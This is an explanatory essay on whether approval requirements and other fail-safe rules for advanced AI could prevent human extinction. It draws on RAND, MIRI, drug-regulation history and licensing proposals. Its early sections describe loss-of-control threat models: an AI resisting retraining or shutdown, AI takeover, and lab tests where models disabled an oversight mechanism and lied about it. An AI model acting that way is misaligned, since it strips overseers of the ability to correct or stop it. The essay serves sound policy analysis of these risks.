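# Whether Fail-Safe Governance of Advanced AI Can Prevent Human Extinction

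## How advanced AI could cause human extinction

Hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of some leading AI companies have publicly said that AI could cause human extinction. Other experts think this is implausible. Some of those who are worried propose rules that default to safety. Under these rules, no company could build or release an advanced AI system until a government approved it, and the law would ban some uses outright, especially military ones. What such rules could prevent depends on how AI might kill everyone, and there are several quite different accounts of that.

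### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images and other data through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. In post-training, the developer refines the result, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The processing used in both stages is the model's compute, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A leading system built from scratch costs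 hundreds of millions of dollars. Its developers do not write its behaviour by hand and cannot fully predict it.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it. A developer can release a model by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting customers use it over the internet, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Models with published weights are called open-weight, and no one can recall them once they are released. Developers usually run a model internally before any release. Outsiders see little of this internal use, though it is extensive. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), AI reportedly writes 75% of developers' new code.

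According to the same panel, by the spring of 2026 the best models answered about 95% of the questions on a test of PhD-level science, up from 36% in 2023, and one model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Many models now run as agents, which are given a goal and tools such as a web browser, and then plan and act with little supervision. The models of late 2026 are more capable still and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. None is yet a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

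### Four routes to extinction

In a loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to hold: the system has abilities that could undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and its deployment gives it the opportunity, such as through access to cloud computers or an energy grid. The tendency can arise without malice if training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wanted, or if the model generalizes incorrectly from its examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

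A flawed goal is harmless in a game, but the worry is about a far more capable system with a similar flaw. Retraining it or switching it off would keep it from reaching its goal, so resisting would serve that goal, whatever it is. On this account, human deaths would be a by-product of pursuing the goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, in which the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are made of atoms it can use for something else.

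Researchers have seen some of the behaviour that a loss of control would require in laboratory tests. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Based on evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. Agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so that reason is now weaker. In July 2026 the United Nations panel wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions.

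A law to prevent loss of control has to constrain developers early. It could forbid training systems above some level of ability, or limit what a trained system may connect to. A rule that applies only at release may come too late, because a system in internal use can already reach some of the company's computers.

Deliberate misuse of advanced AI could give a person, a terrorist group or a hostile state the skill to carry out an attack they could not manage alone. The standard example is an engineered pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It remains hard to assess how far the need for laboratories, ingredients and practical skill still holds novices back. Attackers will not apply for a licence, so the law has to regulate who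 may use a dangerous model, how well its developer guards the weights against theft, and whether the developer may publish them at all. Once the weights are public, the developer has almost no means of preventing misuse, because others can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

War between states is a third route. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), point out that AI could upset the balance of power between nations, which gives a state that is falling behind a motive to sabotage its rival's projects. AI could also worsen a crisis that began over something else, especially if it has a part in nuclear decisions. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* that AI is unlikely to trigger a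 major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises and nuclear deterrence still discourages aggression. Licensing companies does nothing to prevent such a war unless the licence also binds the state. The relevant laws would be limits on military use and agreements between governments.

In the slowest route to extinction, no one intends harm and there may be no decisive moment. Firms and public offices hand more and more tasks to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, until people no longer make the decisions their lives depend on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts such accounts of gradual disempowerment with the older picture of a sudden AI takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one possible pathway, in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from paid work, and eventually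 leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Requiring approval for new models might not affect this process, because it starts with AI that does many jobs well, which is what most people want from it. A law would therefore have to intervene later, in how society adopts AI and in how people without wages get food and housing.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

All four routes could also lead to terrible outcomes short of extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. People could also survive in large numbers under AI systems or a dictatorship they could not remove. Many writers count these outcomes, along with extinction, as existential risks because all of them could permanently ruin humanity's future.

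Well-known probability estimates are hard to interpret because they mix extinction with lesser catastrophes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* presents several as estimates of extinction from loss of control, including 50% from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. But Amodei was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", not the chance that everyone dies, and he included harm done by people, organisations and states. Some measures could also do a lot to prevent lesser catastrophes but little to prevent extinction, or the reverse, so anyone arguing for safety rules has to specify which the rules are meant to prevent.

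### The RAND report

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2025, takes a sceptical approach and considers only extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They based this hypothesis on humans being too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then worked out how an AI might use each of three familiar dangers to kill everybody. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

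If an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads that exist, the result would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive. The explosions could not reach everyone directly. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

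The team was less sure about pathogens. They thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality near 100%, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. Killing the last survivors would be harder, because communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to find and kill them after the people who run the power stations and data centres had also died. The team could not determine whether this is a likely route to extinction, and wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*).

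Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, posed the greatest difficulty for the team's hypothesis. Faster ordinary warming would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimated that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic humanity makes in a year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The Sociable quotes the team as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team added that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

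From the three cases Vermeer's article derives four things that an AI would need, and without all of which its attempt would fail:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means to launch missiles;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it.

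On this view, the killing could not happen by accident in any of the scenarios, though Vermeer allows that someone might well create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". The authors also grant that an attacker might combine methods, so that each could be less lethal. For example, a pathogen would not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving centres of population. A much smaller humanity would also be more exposed to the next natural disaster.

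### Where the experts part ways

Critics of the RAND report mostly don't dispute its arithmetic. The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects that the team measured the wrong thing, because an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. Taking control rarely involves killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. If an AI could gain control with a similar death rate, it would have to kill far fewer people at first. But the Dutch survived the occupation, and the comparison doesn't explain why an AI in control would go on to kill everyone. Explaining that requires the earlier argument about goals and by-products, or an AI that has been instructed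 to kill.

RAND's first requirement, an objective of causing extinction, is open to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophe requires neither hostility nor any explicit intention to harm, and may arise from organisational failure or competition to deploy. But the paper covers the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so its argument could hold for collapse even if RAND is right that extinction requires such an objective.

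On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the best-known public warning, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The sentence gives no probability and no account of how extinction would happen, so someone who accepted every finding in the RAND report could still sign it. Vermeer himself writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all.

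Barnett and Scher, who speak for MIRI's Technical Governance Team and not for the whole institute, hold a far stronger view. They regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and think it would likely end in human extinction. They argue that such systems would far surpass human experts, that competition would push companies to let these systems act on their own, and that nobody knows how to inspect or reliably shape the goals a model acquires in training. They think learning how may take decades. They refer readers to earlier work for the detailed argument.

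Much of the disagreement between RAND and MIRI comes from their different starting points. Vermeer's team at RAND began with known means of killing and asked whether they could cause extinction. This produces numbers that others can check, but it could miss a method no human has thought of. Barnett and Scher at MIRI begin with an opponent more capable than humanity and do not need to name its method. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on humans foreseeing the method, but it leaves very little to test. The Existential Risk Observatory concedes that its own scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it.

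The two camps also draw opposite conclusions about policy. In Scientific American, Vermeer rejects a shutdown of AI development because people care deeply about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict heat-trapping chemicals, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to halt frontier AI development worldwide and then to halt it, for decades if necessary.

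## What a fail-safe rule is and the argument for relying on one

An approval requirement falls between Vermeer's targeted precautions and the worldwide halt that Barnett and Scher want. It forbids an activity, such as training a very capable model, until a public authority licenses it. Authorities make mistakes, run out of money and miss deadlines, so a lot depends on what happens to the activity when they do. Engineers have long used the term "fail-safe" for systems designed to default to a safe state when something goes wrong.

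### The railway brake

In the simplest kind of air brake, the driver stops the train by sending compressed air down a pipe to push the brakes against the wheels. If a hose bursts, the air escapes and the train has no brakes. The American inventor George Westinghouse fixed this with a system in which pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off and each car carries its own tank of compressed air. When the pressure drops, as it does if a hose bursts, a valve on each car lets air from the tank apply the brakes, and the train stops.

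A system is fail-safe if it goes into its safe state when a part of it fails, and fail-open if the activity it controls goes ahead anyway. Applying the definition requires knowing which state is safe and which failures the designer had in mind.

Even Westinghouse's brake is fail-safe only against some failures. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, he released the automatic brakes and relied on hand brakes on seven vehicles and the locomotives' own air brakes, which are of the simple kind and need pressure to hold. The board's shorter *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* describes what happened next. The lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, which stopped its compressor.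 Air then leaked at about one pound per square inch per minute. This weakened the locomotive brakes, but the leak was too slow to trigger the automatic ones. The train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

### How fail-safe differs from similar ideas

A fail-safe system can fail often (Westinghouse assumed that hoses would burst), and it doesn't have to keep working through a fault. An airliner that loses an engine does have to keep working, because it can't simply stop in mid-air, so its designers give it backups.

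An off-switch works only if someone presses it. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, proposes that governments build a "kill switch" for AI with three parts. These are monitoring to detect an emergency, an alarm, and a response that halts training or withdraws a model from use. If any of the three fails, the model keeps running, so the switch is fail-open. Miotti wants regular drills, which would make a failure less likely but would not change that default. *Keep the Future Human* describes a mechanism with the opposite default. An authority would license a model to run for only a limited time or number of operations, and the model would then stop unless the authority renewed its permission.

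Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. The prospect of paying may make the company more careful, but the activity still goes ahead, and after extinction there would be nobody to sue or compensate.

The precautionary principle is easy to confuse with fail-safe design. It usually holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious danger does not justify delaying protection. That is a reason for having a rule, whereas "fail-safe" describes how a rule behaves when something breaks. A legislature could therefore write a very cautious standard into a law that fails open, or write a fail-safe law that lets the regulator grant licences on weak evidence.

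### Nuclear weapons and the always/never problem

A fail-safe design needs a safe state, and some systems, such as nuclear weapons, don't have one. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never detonate otherwise.

Engineers have made a lot of progress on preventing nuclear weapons from detonating by accident. They enclose the critical parts of a warhead in a barrier against stray electricity. Switches called stronglinks are the only way through, and each opens only to its own unique signal. The warhead also contains a weaklink, a part that it needs to detonate and that breaks in a fire or crash before the stronglinks give way. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million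 per accident.

These devices make "always" harder to achieve. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, an engineer's account from Sandia National Laboratories, Weaver points out that any added safety feature is one more part that could turn the weapon into a dud when the president wants to use it. The US Army resisted an extra switch on missile warheads for this reason in the late 1950s.

A nuclear weapon that fails to detonate is harmless in a plane crash but may be dangerous in a confrontation between states. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that if adversaries believed a first strike could make the American arsenal unusable, they would have a powerful incentive to strike early in a crisis. He distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent". A president could guard against impotence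 by letting lower-ranking commanders launch on their own authority, but that would raise the risk of an unauthorised launch, so no single way of setting up the arsenal is safe under every failure.

With AI, the natural candidate for a safe state is not building the system. This is hard to dispute when the danger is loss of control, since a system that doesn't exist can't escape. The safe state is less clear when a system already runs a power grid, because a sudden shutdown could kill people, or when a country fears a rival with better weapons. So fail-safe rules are better suited to deciding whether to start something than whether to stop it.

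### A test for laws

To find out whether a law is fail-safe, suppose that the regulator is late, understaffed, deceived or abolished, and ask what happens to the activity. Take an invented statute with three clauses, in which the threshold is a line, drawn in compute or in capability, above which the rule applies:

1. No one may train a model above the threshold without permission from the AI Authority.
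2. The Authority shall decide each application within 90 days.
3. If the Authority has not decided within 90 days, the applicant may proceed.

The last clause makes the statute fail-open. If the Authority has enough staff to examine ten applications in 90 days and receives forty, thirty models go ahead unexamined. A company with a doubtful model therefore has a strong incentive to overload the Authority with paperwork. If the clause said "may not proceed" instead of "may proceed", those thirty models would have to wait.

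| What goes wrong | "May proceed" | "May not proceed" |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator is late | The model goes ahead unexamined | The model waits |
| The regulator is understaffed | Many models go ahead unexamined | A queue forms |
| A company deceives the regulator | The model goes ahead with permission | The model goes ahead with permission |
| The legislature abolishes the regulator but keeps the prohibition | Every model goes ahead after 90 days | No one can get permission |

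American law has switched from the first default to the second at least twice. Under the drug law of 1938, an application to sell a new medicine took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts how a manufacturer applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative that later proved to cause severe birth defects. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence inadequate and refused the application despite intense pressure from the company. If she had not acted within the 60 days, the company could have sold the drug. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new medicine cannot be sold until the FDA approves it.

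Chemical regulation changed in the same way. Under the 1976 law, a manufacturer could start production if the Environmental Protection Agency took no action within 90 days (Toxic-Free Future, *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act*). Since 2016 the agency has had to make a safety finding first, a change it described as fundamental (EPA, 2016). If the agency misses its deadline, the U.S. Code requires it to refund the manufacturer's fee and still make a decision, and the manufacturer has to wait. If the agency lacks the information to judge a chemical, it must prohibit or limit the chemical as far as needed to protect against unreasonable risk.

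A default of "no" applies only when the regulator gives no decision, so it doesn't protect against deception. A regulator who believes a false account will grant the licence, and only better evidence can prevent that.

If the regulator is abolished, a statutory prohibition still depends on officials and courts to enforce it, and computers keep running until they act. Westinghouse's brakes, by contrast, stop each car with air stored on that car. A legislature willing to abolish the regulator could also repeal the prohibition on the same day. Metered licences are attractive partly because they would build the default into the machines. A law can also weaken gradually, as the brakes at Lac-Mégantic did when they lost air, if each year brings another exemption or a smaller budget.

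Queues create a political problem too. For two decades after 1962, people argued over whether the new drug law made Americans wait longer for medicines than patients elsewhere. According to the FDA, the argument died down after 1992, when companies began paying fees to support reviews and the agency committed to deadlines. A fail-safe rule probably can't last unless the regulator can approve applications reasonably quickly. Otherwise applicants will lobby for repeal or look for a way around the rule. Feaver describes such workarounds in nuclear command as part of a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from leaders give subordinates more reason to invent workarounds that the leaders may not know about.

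A flat ban, such as a ban on a military use of AI, doesn't depend on anyone's review, so a regulator acting too late can't make it fail, though weak enforcement still can.

### The argument in five premises

Several proposals apply this kind of default to AI. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023), written in response to the one-sentence warning about extinction, called for approval of the most capable systems on the model of drug regulation, with the burden of proof on the developer. Miotti would likewise prohibit training above a certain amount of compute unless the developer can show that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. The full argument that such rules, along with bans on the most dangerous uses, would prevent extinction needs five premises:

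1. Every route by which AI could cause extinction passes through an activity that the rules cover.
2. A regulator can recognise a dangerous system in time.
3. Companies comply.
4. States and their armed forces comply.
5. The rules last as long as the danger does, and they create no comparable danger of their own.

If all five are true, the conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

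Thalidomide shows how a strict rule can fail by covering too little. Kelsey never approved the drug, but the manufacturer distributed it to nearly 20,000 American patients, and the FDA later found 17 cases of birth defects linked to it in the United States. Clarke's *50 Years* explains that drug makers at the time routinely sent new medicines to doctors to try out on patients. The approval requirement applied to sales, not to this kind of distribution. An AI law that applied only to release would similarly miss internal use. Gradual disempowerment may be even harder to cover, because it might involve no single act that would require a licence.

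The burden of proof makes the premise about recognising danger less demanding than it looks. Doubtful cases stay forbidden under a fail-safe rule, so the regulator only has to avoid mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, rather than identify every dangerous system. But Miotti concedes that AI experts don't currently know how to show that an advanced system is safe. If that remains true, an honest regulator would refuse every application above the threshold, and the approval requirement would amount to a ban. The rule would then face the same pressure that a drug agency would face if it never approved a drug.

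The argument needs separate premises for compliance by companies and by states because a government can punish a company, but no one has that authority over a powerful government. The government that issues the licences may also exempt its own military. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, argues for including every state because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

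The rules must last as long as the danger does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping dangerous advances until development can proceed without risks such as extinction. That could take decades, and over that time even a small yearly chance of the rules collapsing would add up. The rules must also not create a danger as bad as the one they remove, for instance by provoking a war over enforcement.

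### The strong and weak conclusions

These premises can support the strong conclusion that the rules would prevent extinction from AI, or the weaker one that they would make it less likely. Critics often challenge people who argue for one as though they had argued for the other.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan addressed to policymakers, comes close to the strong conclusion when it states that "with correct execution" its first set of measures "should prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years". A sceptic would doubt much of what correct execution requires, including that companies and states would comply. Preventing superintelligence would also not necessarily prevent extinction, because a weaker system might help someone to make a pathogen. Miotti makes the more modest claim that the proposed measures could substantially reduce the risk.

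The strong conclusion requires all five premises to hold, and that is a lot to ask even when each looks solid. Suppose that each has a 90% chance of being true and that they are independent, meaning that the truth of one makes no difference to the chances of the others. The chance that all five hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

Being 90% confident in all five together requires about 98% confidence in each. If confidence in four stayed at 90% but confidence in the fifth were 50%, confidence in all five together would fall to 33%.

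The other 41% is the chance that at least one premise fails, not the chance of extinction, since humanity might survive such a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction from AI is 10% without any rules, that it is zero if all the premises hold, and that failed rules leave the danger unchanged. The rules would then cut the risk from 10% to about 4%. They would be worth having unless their failure raised the chance of extinction in those cases from 10% to more than about 24%. So an argument that falls well short of the strong conclusion can still give good support to the weak one.

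### When premises fail together

The five premises are almost certainly not independent. An arms race between two countries would give companies a reason to hide their work, armies a reason to ignore the ban, and legislatures a reason to repeal it. It would also pressure the regulator to approve whatever its own country had built.

Sienicki and Sienicki use a version of the multiplication rule that doesn't assume independence. Here, that means multiplying the chance that the first premise holds by the chance that the second holds given the first, and so on. They also warn against multiplying the same set of factors for every kind of catastrophe, because this hides differences between the mechanisms. For example, a single percentage for "coverage" could hide the fact that a rule covers engineered pathogens well but gradual disempowerment hardly at all.

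If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of holding but nothing is known about how they are related, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If they are independent, it is 59%, but a common cause can make it higher. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one-in-five chance of an arms race, and that every premise holds unless there is a race, in which case each has an independent 50% chance of holding. Each premise still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now 81%.

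That supports the strong conclusion in a sense, but the chance that three or more premises fail at once also rises, from under 1% to 10%. When the rules fail in this example, they often fail in several places, leaving little to limit the damage.

Nuclear engineers learned from accidents that one event can disable several safety devices. In January 1961 a bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms, and according to Weaver the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of them. A single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. Multiplying four separate failure rates would have greatly overstated that bomb's safety, because the calculation assumes the mechanisms fail independently.

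### Partial success

A rule that eventually fails may still help by delaying superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of a plan for slowing down, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. The plan aims to spread its development over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of the single year it might otherwise take. On this view, a rule that held for eight years before failing would do some good if people used that time to prepare.

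Rules can also be useful before anyone applies them in full. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", which means developing the ability to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Even someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could support this, since without it we might find out late that we have no way to stop.

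The value of partial success depends on how extinction would happen. If the danger is misuse, stopping nine out of ten would-be attackers prevents most attacks, though the tenth could still succeed. If the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, one project outside the rules might be enough to kill everyone, and the other projects' restraint would only delay it. That restraint could even make matters worse if the careful developers obeyed the rules while a careless one carried on.

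## Government approval of advanced AI

A government that wants to approve advanced AI beforehand must decide whether to license the company, each training run, the company's own use of a finished model, the model's release, or the large computer clusters they all depend on. Each choice covers some routes to extinction and leaves others open, so the decision largely determines whether the premise about coverage is true.

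### What a government could license

A licence for the company would work like a banking licence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested something close to this in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. The regulator could examine a company's security and management once instead of for every model, and the company would risk its whole business by cheating. But a well-run company can still train a dangerous model, and a company licence doesn't require anyone to examine the model itself.

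Licensing each training run gives the government its earliest chance to refuse. If the company obeys a refusal, the model is never trained, so it can't escape human control and nobody can steal its weights. But the regulator has to judge a model that nobody has built yet. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after deploying it. A company can also make an old model more capable by giving it better tools or more post-training, which a licence for new runs might not cover.

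A licence for internal use would cover the time between training and release, when a developer's staff and agents are already using the model. It could, for instance, forbid giving the model control of the computers that will train its successor. This stage is hard to police because outsiders see no sale or launch. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, puts unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, first among the challenges to its scheme.

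Release is the easiest stage to police because it happens in public, and several American bills concentrate on it. A release licence is most useful against misuse. The regulator can require safeguards to keep the model from helping people make pathogens, or refuse to let a developer publish the model's weights, which could never be recalled. But a release licence comes too late if the model escapes or someone steals it before release.

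The remaining option is to license the computers. Governments could let a company gather enough chips for frontier training only if it accepts oversight. Belfield argues that this training is unusually easy to monitor because it needs huge, expensive and visible facilities. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If 2024 trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Licensing comes closest to Westinghouse's brake, since a company without chips can't train a frontier model even if inspections fail. But once a company has a licensed cluster, regulators can learn little from the licence alone about what the company runs on it.

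Combining several of these licences would cover much more of the danger from loss of control and misuse than any one of them alone. None of them does much about gradual disempowerment.

### Drug approval as the model

Most plans for approving AI borrow from the regulation of medicines, where the company has the burden of proof. The company pays for and runs experiments to show that its product is safe, and the regulator checks them. If the results are inconclusive, the product stays off the market.

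American drug law took this form in stages, after disasters. In 1937 S.E. Massengill tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent 633 crates of it around the country. *Certified Safe* recounts that the medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Congress had favoured a drug safety law for some time but passed one only after these deaths, and it passed the stricter law of 1962 only after the thalidomide disaster. Nobody could tighten an AI law after extinction, so the law would have to be strict enough beforehand.

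Researchers test a new medicine in phases. After laboratory and animal tests, they usually give it to a few dozen people to look for dangerous effects and find a tolerable dose. If that goes well, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and then to hundreds or thousands to measure its benefits and rarer side effects. Doctors continue to report problems after the medicine goes on sale. Because more people receive the medicine only as evidence about it grows, a dangerous drug should harm dozens of people rather than millions.

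American drug law is fail-safe for sales but fail-open for early trials. A company cannot sell a medicine until the FDA approves it, but it may generally start the first human trial 30 days after filing an application unless the FDA objects. The weaker default for trials is tolerable because the first trial puts only a few volunteers at risk. The equivalent stage for AI is training and internal testing, where a loss of control could begin. A legislature that copied drug law exactly would therefore let developers start that stage without explicit approval, even though it should require approval.

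Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, doubts that the agency's approval model transfers well to AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that the product is hard to define, and that its harms are too uncertain for anyone to give them reliable probabilities and may spread to people who never used it. They also note that many organisations share in building and deploying an AI system, whereas a drug usually has one sponsor. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they suggest that governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods.

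Defining the product seems manageable, since a law can require a new approval whenever a developer substantially changes a model. The uncertainty is much harder to address. If 3,000 patients take a medicine and none suffers a particular side effect, a statistician can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. No such calculation exists for an event that has never happened and could happen only once. A regulator worried about extinction has to test for warning signs instead, such as the ability to help design a pathogen or a tendency to resist being switched off, and then judge how much they reveal about the real danger.

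### A full approval scheme, step by step

*Certified Safe* takes its procedure mainly from aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration certifies each new type of aircraft. It credits that system with a remarkable record of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, over more than ten million flights a year. Its version for AI has four steps:

1. A company that plans to train a model above a compute threshold applies for authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's capabilities will develop, and verifies that it has taken the agreed safety and security measures.
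2. While the regulator monitors the training, the two sides write a "certification basis". The regulator lists what the model must satisfy before anyone may legally deploy it, and the company plans experiments to demonstrate each item.
3. After training, the company carries out the experiments and the regulator verifies them.
4. If the model satisfies every item, the regulator issues a deployment card with the legal conditions of use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

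Suppose a company expects its model to solve 10% of a set of hacking problems halfway through training, but the model solves 40%. *Certified Safe* recommends considering checks on partly trained models because they reveal how predictable and manageable the training is. In this case, the check shows that the company doesn't understand what it is building. The regulator could stop the run or add a stricter requirement on hacking. If the finished model failed only that requirement, it would still get no card and the company could not deploy it.

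The scheme is fail-safe at the start and at the end, because a regulator who does nothing issues neither an authorisation nor a card. It could be weaker in the middle, because if one authorisation covers the whole run, training continues unless someone intervenes, and an overworked regulator might not read the halfway results until the run is over. Authorising the company to train only as far as the next checkpoint would fix this, though its expensive computers would then sit idle whenever the regulator was late.

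Belfield describes a more gradual route that starts from duties governments had already introduced or proposed by 2024. At first, companies would notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do. Eventually each run might need a regulator's approval beforehand, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do. The run should happen only if the regulator is confident that the risks are low enough.

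The other parts of Belfield's plan would tighten in the same way. Companies would first tell the government how they protect their model weights, and would later have to meet fixed standards. In 2024, no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, so none could be counted on to stop a criminal syndicate, let alone a hostile state. Data centres would first report large training jobs. Later, auditors might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with a secret training run. Companies would first share their safety tests, and would later need permission to release their models.

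The gradual route is easier to get through a legislature, but it is fail-open during most of its stages, because a company that only has to notify the government can go ahead without an answer. It also depends on the early steps staying in place. Several of those steps in the United States came from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Belfield expects the complete set of institutions, including international ones, to take years or decades, which would be too slow if the danger arrives sooner.

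### Early proposals and China's filing rule

Licensing entered the political debate in 2023 with Altman's testimony, the Future of Life Institute's call for approval on the model of drug regulation, and a widely cited paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*. In the paper, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) argued that governments would need safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were doing, and a way to enforce compliance. They discussed licences for deployment, and possibly for development, as one means of enforcement. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework that included licensing by an independent body.

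Unlike these proposals, China's approval rule is already in force. Under the country's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Officially this is only a "filing", but in practice companies complete the process before they launch. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes lists of the services that have got through, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024.

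The main purpose of the measures is to control what chatbots tell people. They require services to uphold "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard sets out how companies should test for this. For example, a company prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those used in the test. The rules also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. They exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public.

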